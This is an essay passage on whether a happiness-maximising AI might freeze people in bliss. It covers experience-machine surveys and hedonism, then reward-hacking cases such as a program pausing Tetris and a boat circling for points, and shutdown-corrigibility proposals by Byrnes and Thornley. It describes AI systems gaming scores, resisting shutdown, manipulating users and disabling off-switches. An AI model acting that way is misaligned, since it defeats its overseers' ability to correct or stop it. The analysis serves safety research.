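Attachment to the present life probably explains part of the rise from 16% to 54.5%, but we can't attribute all of it to that, because Weijers also changed whose life was at stake and emphasised how much more enjoyable the machine had been. He concludes that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks cognitive biases help explain why people refuse the machine, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find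 fulfilment there.

Rowland's result suggests that people give reality some weight, though perhaps not much. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, argue that comparisons like this have a "freebie problem". When one option includes an extra good and requires no sacrifice, people may choose it without thinking the extra good matters much. Even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true has a reason to pick reality, in case hedonism is false. Rowland also didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference.

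In another survey, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill that changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. This is closer to the case of a machine that makes people permanently content but leaves them at work and among friends. According to the encyclopedia, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Many people who would refuse to live in a simulation may be willing to feel happier than their real circumstances warrant.

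### What hedonists can say

Hedonists can question whether our intuitions about vast stretches of time are good evidence. Nobody has lived for a thousand years, let alone 77 million. We probably imagine the oyster's life as a long, dull afternoon and add the boredom we would feel, although the oyster feels none. A million years and a billion years seem much the same to us, but the oyster would have a thousand times as much pleasure in a billion. This is a good reason to be less confident that Haydn's life is better, but not a reason to think the oyster's life is better. It also doesn't affect Velleman's examples, which fit into ordinary lifetimes.

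Moral judgements may also influence how people respond to the experience machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that when people compare a real life with an identical simulated one, they may prefer the real one because it does more for others. Bramble finds explanations of this kind interesting but doesn't think they fully account for people's reluctance to plug in.

Some pleasures would stop being pleasant if they were prolonged. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, discusses Justin Gosling's example of a person who enjoys a faint whiff of scent partly because it is fleeting, and who would feel sick if it lingered. Crisp defends hedonism, on which the value of an experience depends on how enjoyable it is at the time and how much of it there is. A hedonist machine would therefore have no reason to prolong the whiff, but it might repeat it.

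Epicurus, by contrast, taught that once the pain of lacking something is gone, bodily pleasure can vary but can't increase. He also said that infinite time and finite time contain equal pleasure, if one measures the limits of pleasure by reason. Don (2023), a contributor to the EpicureanFriends forum, gives the Greek text of this saying from a Vatican manuscript.

If Epicurus was right, a life in which someone lacks nothing is as pleasant as a life can be, even if it never changes. Neither variety nor extra length would improve it, so the oyster's life can't be better than Haydn's just because it lasts longer. A machine built on this theory would have no reason to produce ecstasy, but it could still remove people's wants by altering the people. Someone rewired to want only to lie on the ground, as in Muehlhauser and Helm's example, lacks nothing while lying there.

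Bramble makes variety part of hedonism instead. He starts from Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who lives in a pigsty and spends his time in sexual activities with the pigs. Porky enjoys himself enormously and is never hurt, lonely or bored, but he has no friends and knows nothing interesting. Most of us think his life is poor, however long it lasts. Bramble explains this partly by suggesting that the pleasures of love, learning and art may be more intense than they seem, because people are too absorbed in other things to notice them. He also claims that a pleasure that brings nothing new to a person's life does not in itself make that life better. Every friend and every good novel can offer a new kind of pleasure, but Porky's pleasures soon repeat.

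This seems to undervalue the pleasure of someone who loves her morning coffee. Bramble answers that the coffee may taste subtly different in a new café or during a new conversation. Even if it doesn't, it can relax her or keep her going until the next new pleasure.

On Bramble's view, the first playing of Bostrom's one-minute recording would add something to a person's life, but the next billion would add nothing. A hedonist can therefore reject the loop without giving up hedonism. But Bramble doesn't say that repeated pleasures make a life worse, so the loop is bad for someone only because it takes the place of new pleasures. If a machine had already given them every new pleasure they were capable of, they would lose nothing by spending the rest of time in the loop.

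*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that Bramble faces a dilemma over pain. If repeated pains still count, a thousandth identical headache makes a life worse even though a thousandth identical pleasure can't make it better, an asymmetry the paper rejects as deeply implausible. If they don't count, an eternity of a pleasure someone has already felt would be no better for them than an eternity of a pain they have already felt. If each repetition instead counted half as much as the one before, the pleasure would rank above the pain, but an eternity of the same agony would be only twice as bad as feeling it once.

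### Imposing a pleasant life on people

Even if permanent bliss would be good for someone, it might be wrong to force it on them. Nozick asks whether you would choose to plug in. In his 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and people decide for themselves whether to use them. In the frozen-pleasure argument, the AI would put people in a state of pleasure without letting them choose.

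A hedonist about well-being can object to this too. Crisp points out that hedonism about what is good for a person allows for other values, including moral ones. A hedonist could believe that permanent bliss would be best for their neighbour, and also that it would be seriously wrong to drag the neighbour into a tank. They would have to say that using force wronged the neighbour but harmed them only through the fear and pain it caused. Bramble's main argument for hedonism is that nothing can harm a person unless it affects how their experiences feel.

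A hedonistic utilitarian has fewer grounds to object, because on their view a refusal matters only through its effects on pleasure and pain. Later joy could therefore outweigh the refusal, just as it could outweigh a protest in the calculations of Hibbard's machine.

Even if everyone in Weijers's survey had thought the machine best for Boris, nobody would have had permission to put him in it. But a person in constant pain might have good reason to ask for the machine, and agreeing to that request would not impose anything on them. The request has to come before the machine changes them, because a machine that can make people happy with their new lives can also make them say that they agreed.

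A rule requiring consent would protect anyone who refused an unchanging pleasant life, whether or not such a life is bad. It would do less to prevent an AI from filling the universe with tiny, blissful artificial minds, because a mind that doesn't exist yet can't refuse, and one designed to love its unchanging life wouldn't want to. If the AI created these minds without harming anyone already alive, we couldn't object that it had overridden the new minds' wishes. We would have to decide whether their lives were good and whether something better could have existed in their place.

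## Trained agents that paused a game, drove in circles or kept things still

Programmers have built small systems whose objectives led them to stop, go round in circles or keep the things around them from changing. Nobody has built a machine that could fill the universe with blissful minds or hold people in a state of pleasure. None of the small systems had human happiness as its objective, and most acted only in a video game or on a tiny grid. Because they are small, it is easier to see what each one was scored on, and whether stopping or circling scored well.

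### A program that paused Tetris

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that played games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a console from the 1980s. Murphy didn't give it the rules or a definition of winning. It used a short recording of his play to find places in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory where the values tended to go up, and its objective was to make those values go up further. To choose its next ten frames of input, about a sixth of a second of play, it simulated some 40 short sequences of button presses, followed each with 40 possible futures, and picked the sequence that did best on this objective.

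The program did well at Super Mario Bros. and badly at Tetris, a game in which falling blocks pile up unless the player clears them by completing rows. Placing a block earns a few points immediately, which the program probably counted as progress, so it piled up blocks as quickly as possible and never completed a row. Just before the block that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

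The program could pause because Murphy had pressed the start button to get through the menus, and the same button pauses the game. He explained why pausing scored well using Bubble Bobble, another game in which the program paused when it was in trouble. Some of the memory values it was designed to raise tracked things like the position in the background music, which keep rising while the game is paused. During development, Murphy sometimes found that every future the program was comparing consisted of waiting. He had to limit how often it could reuse any one snippet of input and make sure that some futures were always random.

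Unlike the machine in the frozen-pleasure argument, Murphy's program stopped in a terrible position, because the futures it generated were even worse. It looked at most 800 frames ahead, or about 13 seconds. In Bubble Bobble, it once paused for about a thousand frames, generating new futures until one looked good, then resumed the game and killed three monsters.

### A boat that drove in circles

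Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

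Of the systems here, this one is the most like Bostrom's bliss loop. Each hit adds the same amount to the score, however often the boat has hit that target before, so the agent settled into a short cycle with a high average, as the best-cycle result predicts. If each target counted only once, the lagoon would be worth three hits in total and the boat would have to move on to score more. It would then have a reason to tour the course, but still none to cross the finish line. The boat's agent did not know that anyone wanted it to finish a race, unlike Bostrom's AI or recent language models that exploit a score while knowing what their designers intended.

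DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate a danger of reward shaping, or giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. These rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A designer can make them potential-based by attaching a number to each situation, such as how many metres of the course the boat has covered, and rewarding the change in that number. Gains and losses cancel over a full circle, as they did when the worked model rewarded improvement, so circling earns nothing. The result is an end-state utility, which suits a racing boat.

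As in the worked model, this fails if gains are rewarded but losses aren't penalised. In 1998, researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

OpenAI suggested having the boat's agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone tries to finish the race, or from people's ratings of its attempts. A very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Both remedies rely on people recognising that the behaviour is wrong, which was easy in this case because the boat was on fire.

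### An agent that took away someone's dinner

Some researchers want to prevent agents from doing damage that their designers forgot to mention, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. One approach is to penalise the agent for changing the world. At each step it receives

task reward − β × *d*(current state, baseline state),

where *d* measures how far the world has departed from a baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty. An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started.

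Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a grid world representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt.

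Their measure of departure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0).

Here *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less than 1 for states that take longer to reach. For example, suppose the agent can reach all 20 states at the start, and 8 of them contain an uneaten dish. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can't reach those 8, and the penalty is 8/20, or 0.4. The agent can avoid some of this penalty by stopping the person from eating the dish.

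The trained agent took the dish off the belt and scored 0, on a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the interference the test was designed to detect. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Krakovna and colleagues had tried eight penalty strengths, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best result. Weakening the penalty couldn't help much, because the agent lost no reward by taking the dish, so even a slight penalty was enough to make it do so.

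This agent comes closer than the others to holding the world still. Its score compared every moment with one fixed snapshot and involved no theory of happiness. In a household, a child's growing up would register as damage under the same score.

The result changes if the baseline is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing. In the invented example, the person would have eaten the dish anyway, so the 8 states are out of reach in both worlds and the penalty is 0. The agent therefore has no reason to interfere, and its behaviour with this baseline was nearly ideal.

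However, the new baseline causes a problem called offsetting. In a second grid world, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. Under five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and then put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. By the same reasoning, a machine that cured someone of a fatal disease would incur a penalty for as long as that person stayed alive.

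To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the world with what it would have been like if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then pays for each action once, at the moment it collects the reward for it. Some effects take time to appear, as when a vase on a belt breaks several steps later, so the method also runs both worlds forward with the agent doing nothing and compares the two futures. With discounted relative reachability, the three baselines gave these results:

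| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | Takes the dish away | Saves the vase |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back |
| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase |

The last baseline still depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. The experiments also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. A machine looking after people would have to work out how their lives would have gone without it, which is much harder than predicting the movement of a conveyor belt.

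### Curious agents and the noisy television

Curiosity-driven agents are rewarded for novelty. They learn to predict what they will see next, and they get more reward the worse their prediction is. The reward is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the agent gave to what happened. As a room becomes familiar, the agent predicts it better and gets less reward for looking at it. Because its reward depends on its history, such an agent might seem safe from getting stuck.

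In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents got no reward for scoring and no signal that a game had ended. In 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the agents processed the image, they still outscored an agent that pressed buttons at random. They avoided dying because death sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times and could predict. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies became so long that they hit a limit of the game emulator, which began to cycle through background colours at random.

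Burda and colleagues then tested a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem. They used a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. But when the researchers added a television to the maze, with an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically. Given enough time, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

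The television attracts the agent because no amount of learning makes it predictable. Suppose it has eight equally likely channels. Even an agent that has learned this perfectly gives each channel a probability of 1/8, so every press earns −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprise. A fully familiar room earns −log₂ 1 = 0. The agent therefore repeats one action while its observations keep changing. The repetition penalty in the worked model wouldn't have stopped it, since the picture is rarely the same twice in a row. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) calls this effect the "couch-potato" issue and credits the name to a 2018 paper by Nikolay Savinov and colleagues.

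According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991 and dealt with the noisy-TV problem the same year. A later method had agents predict only the parts of a scene that their own actions affect, which should make them ignore random flicker. It fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent's actions then affect the noise. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents carried a television around a maze. Two curiosity methods, one of them designed to resist the noisy-TV problem, gave their highest rewards for watching it. The more resistant method did only slightly better in the maze than an agent with no curiosity, scoring 0.9 against 0.85.

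Schmidhuber's own solution was to reward falling prediction errors instead of large ones. If the agent's surprise at the television is 3 bits both before and after a press, it has learned nothing and gets no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the problem as still open and takes a similar approach, rewarding learning progress. This approach is close to Yudkowsky's standard for boredom, under which an activity stays interesting only while it can teach someone something. A random screen fails that standard because there is nothing to learn from the new images it keeps showing.

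### Language models that stall, loop or lose their balance

All these agents were built for one kind of game or grid, and most learned by trial and error. Language models learn mainly from text and can take on many tasks, so they might not get stuck in the same ways. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some models stopped too soon and others couldn't stop, but usually for different reasons than the game and grid agents.

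*InferenceBench* (2026), in which AI agents try to make a language-model server run faster, describes an agent that stopped experimenting after one restart of the server ran out of memory, although it had a working server and plenty of time left. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) used three models to search for the best solution to numerical problems, with 60 runs each. The search stagnated in 16 runs with Qwen3.5, 5 with GPT-5-mini and 1 with DeepSeek-V4, while conventional evolutionary algorithms never stagnated.

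In *SimulCost* (2026), which tests models on setting up physics simulations, some models found an acceptable answer early but kept looking for the best one, even though their instructions said that every attempt added to the cost. *HarnessBank* (2026) found that the main failure in four of six areas was that the model kept reasoning until it used up its budget, without producing an answer. On a coding test, switching off the model's reasoning after each such failure worked better than giving it a budget sixteen times larger.

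These models did badly at their own tasks, whereas the boat earned a very high score. The agent that gave up after one failure hadn't found a state worth staying in, and we can't attribute its stopping to its objective.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, looked more directly for runaway maximising. They gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple tasks in which the best policy was to keep something in balance. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step the model received the rules, the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, and returned one or two whole numbers. The rewards for different goals were shown separately and never added together.

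In the simplest task, the model has to keep one quantity near a target. The quantity changes at random by between −5 and +3 each step, which lowers it by 1 on average, and the model can add any amount. It gets 1 point for each unit it adds, but when the quantity is more than 10 away from the target, it loses 10 points for each unit of the distance. A model that adds 5 every step raises the quantity by about 4 a step. After ten steps the quantity is about 40 above the target, and the model loses about 400 points a step while gaining 5. A second task has two independent quantities of this kind.

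In the third task, the model harvests a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left. Under Pihlakas and Kuriakose's formula, a model that starts with the maximum of 20 units can take 5 at every step, and the resource will grow back to 20 each time. If it takes everything at once, it gets 20 units and then only 1 per step, for a total of 119 over the run instead of 500. The designers wanted a nearly constant harvest here, so an unvarying policy can be the right one.

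In the last task, the model divides up to 10 units per step between two totals that start at 110 and 120. The larger a total is, the less an addition to it earns, and the model loses points when the totals drift apart. After ten steps of putting everything into the larger total, the model earns about 4.7 points for its latest addition and loses 54 for the imbalance. If it had kept the totals level, it would earn about 6.2 and lose nothing.

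*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that both models largely managed the single quantity. With two quantities, both repeatedly pushed one far beyond its target, and one model added more at each step than at the step before. In the harvesting task, one model took too much, though it never used up the resource. The other let the resource grow to its maximum and then took too little, often falling into a needless repeating pattern. In the last task, both models frequently added to one total and ignored the other. They did much better with an explicit hint to balance the two, but still failed occasionally.

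The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong, and they rarely recovered afterwards. This happened even though the history was far from filling their context windows. Pihlakas and colleagues compare this with Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model in that test had some runs that went off course, including "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered, and these failures had no clear connection with a full context window either.

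The evidence is limited because both models date from 2024, there were only ten runs of each task, and the researchers identified the patterns by reading the logs. It also isn't clear that the models were maximising anything. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that training may have given them a tendency to maximise one goal without limit, but they also suggest "self-imitation drift", in which a model predicts its next action from the pattern of its recent ones. A model that has just answered 3, 4 and 5 might answer 6 because 6 continues the series, whatever the rewards are.

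These explanations predict different results if the model couldn't see its earlier actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the tasks are simple enough to do without the history. If removing the history stopped the runaway behaviour, the models had probably been copying their earlier actions. If a model that saw only the rules and the current state still pushed a quantity far past its target, the case for a tendency to maximise would be much stronger.

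## Judging the course of events instead of the result: proposals by Byrnes and Thornley

The CoastRunners agent could circle its lagoon indefinitely because each hit scored the same regardless of what had happened before. A machine whose goal concerned the whole course of events might behave better. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, both propose goals that depend on more than the final result. Both want a machine that people can switch off, and neither discusses freezing people in a state of pleasure. But people who could reliably switch off a happiness maximiser would have a chance to stop it before it operated on anyone.

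### Preferences about the future and other preferences

Byrnes distinguishes preferences about the future state of the world from all other preferences. An agent with only preferences about future states chooses between plans by how the world will be after it has carried them out, usually long after. If it has other preferences too, its choice can depend on what happens while it carries out the plan.

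He illustrates this with a restaurant customer from an essay by Yudkowsky. The customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and so on. This is self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza they end up with, but it makes sense if they don't care about pizza and are paying for the fun of making the waiter run to the kitchen.

One commenter described an agent that wants the universe to contain diamonds while the stars last and paperclips afterwards. Byrnes replied that this is still purely a preference about future states, as is caring about both the year 3000 and the year 4000. Both examples belong in this category because the period in which the agent carries out its plan has little influence on its decision.

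His distinction therefore differs from the one between static and dynamic utility functions. In the worked model, a machine with 100 steps gets a total of 881 points for operating on everyone at once, and the step in which it operates contributes −10 to that total, so its preferences are almost entirely about the future. The same is true of a machine that wants life in the year 4000 to be unlike life in the year 3000, but its utility function is dynamic because it compares one time with another.

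Byrnes originally called the other category "preferences over trajectories", but he dropped the phrase because it confused readers. One commenter had objected that such preferences are still about consequences in the physical world, and cited a finding by the researcher Alex Turner that they would lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states.

### Scoring a plan on control as well as results

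Byrnes wants AI systems to be corrigible in a narrow sense. Such an AI lets people shut it down or change its goals, and repairs its off-switch if the switch breaks. It also doesn't press the switch itself or talk anyone into pressing it.

He doubts that preferences about future states alone can produce this behaviour. Suppose an AI wants whatever future its human overseer would want. It might still resist shutdown, kill the overseer, take apart their brain to find out exactly what they preferred, and then bring that future about.

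Byrnes's alternative is an AI that gives each possible plan two scores. For a paperclip maximiser, one score measures how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe". The other measures how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks the plan with the highest combined score.

The word "remain" matters because an AI that only wanted humans to *end up* in control could take power from them now and give it back much later. Byrnes compares "remaining in control" to the idea of going to a football game, which includes what people do on the way, what happens while they are there and what they expect afterwards. People recognise such ideas easily, and he expects advanced AI systems to do so too.

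We can apply the sketch to happiness with invented numbers. Suppose switching on everyone's pleasure centres scores 1 for happiness and 0 for control, while improving medicine and shortening the working week scores 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, the averages are 0.5 and 0.8, so the machine chooses medicine and shorter hours. It switches on the pleasure centres only if happiness gets more than three-quarters of the weight. If the machine multiplied the scores instead, switching on the pleasure centres would score 0, however high its happiness score.

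A weighted average gives little protection if the happiness score has no upper limit, because enough happiness will outweigh any loss of control. Even a high score for control does not rule out an unvarying life, since people could stay in control while living one.

### Objections to Byrnes's sketch

One commenter pointed out that earlier research on corrigibility wasn't limited to future states. A paper on "indifference" methods, which try to make an AI not care whether people press its off-switch, had defined reward on histories. Another paper's utility function covered the complete history of its three-step example, which consisted of an action, an observation and a second action. A third gave a reward at every step. Byrnes admitted he hadn't read the indifference paper, and he changed his post. He still thought Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares expected powerful AIs to care only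 about the distant future and had overlooked AIs that also care about other things and are only modestly less powerful.

Another commenter complained that the proposal was too abstract to criticise. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had worked on the problem for longer and in more concrete terms without solving it. The commenter asked Byrnes to invent a toy world and write down "the humans remain in control" as a mathematical function of what happens in it. Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalise vague ideas about extended events, though human brains plainly manage to use them. He said he was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, not presenting a finished plan, and added that he had become somewhat more sceptical of the approach. His reply is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means that nobody can yet check whether the proposal would work.

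The same commenter expected that a strong optimiser would find undesirable ways to get a high score from any such combination. Someone else made the related point that an AI rewarded by a detector of corrigibility would learn to fool the detector. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. The idea of saving the rainforest is in her own head, and she uses it to judge her plans. She would refuse an experience machine that would make her believe she had saved the rainforest, because that plan fails by her own standard.

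This answers the worry about deliberate cheating, but it doesn't ensure that Sally's idea is the right one. Byrnes imagines asking Sally and her colleague Ahmed whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving the rainforest, and whether destroying the forest and simulating it atom by atom would. They would probably disagree about some of these cases, and one might then do something the other strongly opposed. An AI's idea of control could be just as uncertain in unusual cases. If it used perfectly accurate arguments to persuade people to ask for permanent bliss, they would be in control when they asked, but it is unclear whether they would remain in control afterwards.

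Byrnes suggests that an AI could notice when a plan separates the parts of a familiar idea in this way, and then lower the plan's score or ask a human. He calls this an important, hard and open question. He is hopeful because he knows of no argument that the problem dooms the whole approach.

Another objection is that a history contains only what actually happens. Byrnes had given a simple example of a preference for corrigibility, which ranks "I press the off-switch and the AI turns off" above "I press the off-switch and the AI stays on". A commenter replied that an AI with this preference has a reason to influence whether anyone presses the switch. People want the switch to *cause* the AI to turn off, and whether it does depends on what would happen if they pressed it.

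The difference matters for people in a machine's care. Imagine two societies in which nobody ever asks the machine to stop, but only in the first would it have stopped if asked. The visible events are the same in both, so a score based only on those events would be the same too. Byrnes replied that a history could also include what goes on inside the AI, such as what it is trying to do. He added that the idea of control he had in mind would involve causes and what could have happened but didn't.

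### Whether a record of the past is enough

Some readers doubted that the distinction between states and histories holds at all, because a state of the world can include records of earlier events. If someone writes every event in a logbook, a preference about the logbook's contents in a hundred years can be a preference about everything that happens until then.

Byrnes answered with two extreme cases. If the AI can tamper with the logbook, it will, and it behaves like any other agent that pursues a future result. If the logbook is perfect and nobody can alter it, the AI effectively has preferences about history, and the logbook is just part of how its designers gave it those preferences.

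Byrnes also accepted the more general point that any ranking of histories up to 2050 could be rewritten as a ranking of states in 2050, much as the worked model turned histories into states. This is because the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world in 2050 determines everything that led up to it. But a wish to tell the truth right now would then become an unfathomably complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. He therefore claims only that there may be no realistic way to define a corrigible goal in terms of future states.

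### Every behaviour maximises something

Utility functions over histories also have the opposite problem of allowing too much, because, as Shah argues, any behaviour maximises at least one of them. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives a history 1 point if every action the agent takes in it is the one the agent would actually take, and 0 otherwise. The agent always gets 1 point, which is the maximum.

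AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains Shah's point with the standard example of a creature that just twitches. A history in which the creature twitches on schedule gets 1 point, and any history in which it stops to do something useful gets 0. A utility function can be constructed the same way for a machine that freezes everyone in bliss and for one that never touches anybody.

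So if an engineer says that a machine "has preferences over trajectories", we learn nothing about what it will do unless the engineer also says which preferences it has, or at least which ones it can't have.

Byrnes gives an example of how such limits lead to predictions. If an AI cares only about how the world will be in ten years, we can guess that it will try to gain power, even without knowing which future it wants. If it cares only about how the world will be in five seconds, and gets new preferences every five seconds, it will look much less like an agent pursuing a goal. If it cares only about what it is doing at the moment, it won't look like one at all.

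### Thornley's agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes a limit precise enough to support mathematical proofs. In his proposal, a trajectory ends when people shut the agent down, so its length is the number of steps before shutdown. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
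2. The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

A POST-agent can't have an ordinary utility function over all trajectories. Suppose Y and Z both last ten steps, the agent prefers Z to Y, and X lasts five steps. The agent has no preference between X and Y, or between X and Z. A utility function would have to give X the same number as both Y and Z, although Z's number is higher than Y's. The agent therefore violates completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Thornley argues that such preferences are common in everyday life. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose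 mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

Thornley deliberately gives up completeness. An agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown only if a short and a long trajectory are exactly equally good. Even a small improvement to the long one gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. A POST-agent stays neutral however good or bad either trajectory becomes.

To train such an agent, Thornley would lower its reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, while preventing it from remembering the lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to choose a length at random. He and his colleagues have tested this on simple reinforcement-learning agents, and it worked well.

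### From POST to neutrality

Real agents choose between lotteries, because they can't be sure when people will shut them down. Thornley therefore extends POST to lotteries, using three further conditions. First, the agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Second, its preferences are never circular. Third, if it had a preference between any lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it would also have one in the clearest such cases, where one option is very likely to be better and is never worse. He proves from these conditions that a POST-agent has preferences only between lotteries with exactly the same possible lengths.

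The next condition is that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. If you like every flavour on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel. Together with the previous result, this condition implies Neutrality, meaning the agent never gives anything up to change the odds of stopping at one time instead of another.

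Thornley illustrates Neutrality with a badly trained agent that cares only about paperclips. If the agent resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to survive for a second step.

| | If it stops after one step | If it stops after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

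An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one column at a time and allows shutdown because doing so is better in both columns.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which each option is better for a different length. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions when it compares lotteries of a single length, which gives it a separate utility function *u*ᵢ for each length *i*. Further conditions on the agent's indifference put these functions on a common scale and make its preferences transitive. He then proves Neutrality+, which says that the agent chooses X over Y whenever

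∑ *u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) > ∑ *u*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ),

where *X*ᵢ is what X yields if people shut the agent down after *i* steps. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. In one example, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. They would still save money, but they wouldn't bother to resist death.

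These proofs apply to any agent that meets the conditions, but they don't show that training will produce one. The conclusion that a neutral agent never resists shutdown also requires that resisting always leaves the agent worse off in some way. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true but gives exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only off-switch because that was the most convenient place. It might also arrange in advance for a robot to resist its shutdown if the agent gets good news, because this improves the average result in the cases where the agent runs for longer. He thinks the drawbacks of such arrangements would usually deter the agent.

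### A neutral agent can still choose bliss

POST doesn't determine which of two equally long trajectories is better. Thornley regards this as its great advantage, because designers can make an agent safe to shut down without first solving the difficult problem of human values. But a POST-agent can therefore prefer whichever trajectory contains more pleasure, even if everybody in it relives the same minute.

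In the worked model, suppose people might shut the machine down after either 5 or 20 steps, and its utility for each length is total happiness. Ordinary life gives utilities of 30 and 120, for a total of 150. Operating at once gives 26 and 161, for a total of 187, so a machine that satisfies Neutrality+ operates.

The neutral machine would operate on people even if doing so were almost certain to provoke an early shutdown. Suppose people are 99% likely to shut the machine down after 5 steps if it operates, and 1% likely if it doesn't. For an ordinary maximiser of expected happiness, operating is worth about 27 and leaving people alone is worth 119, so it leaves them alone unless it can prevent the shutdown. The neutral machine operates because it ignores the change in probability.

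Thornley acknowledges this kind of recklessness. In his example, a neutral agent steals $2 for its user instead of earning $1 honestly, although stealing makes it very likely that people will shut it down before it can earn another $100. He replies that people can then retrain it to care about not stealing. Because it doesn't resist, they can correct it as often as they need to.

This reply works less well when the agent's mistake changes the people who would correct it. After the operation, everyone is in bliss and may not want to press the off-switch. The machine gave up nothing to avoid shutdown. It operated on people to make them happy, and the loss of anyone willing to press the switch was a side effect, like the factory. Thornley recommends installing several independent off-switches so that an agent is unlikely to block them all by accident. But if every switch needs a person who wants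 to use it, one operation disables them all. A timer that shut the machine down unless somebody renewed its permission might be safer, provided that people in bliss didn't keep renewing it.

Thornley says that an AI resists shutdown if it avoids it by manipulating the user, but not if it avoids it by satisfying the user. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, which rewires people to want what it can easily provide, arguably manipulates and satisfies them at the same time.

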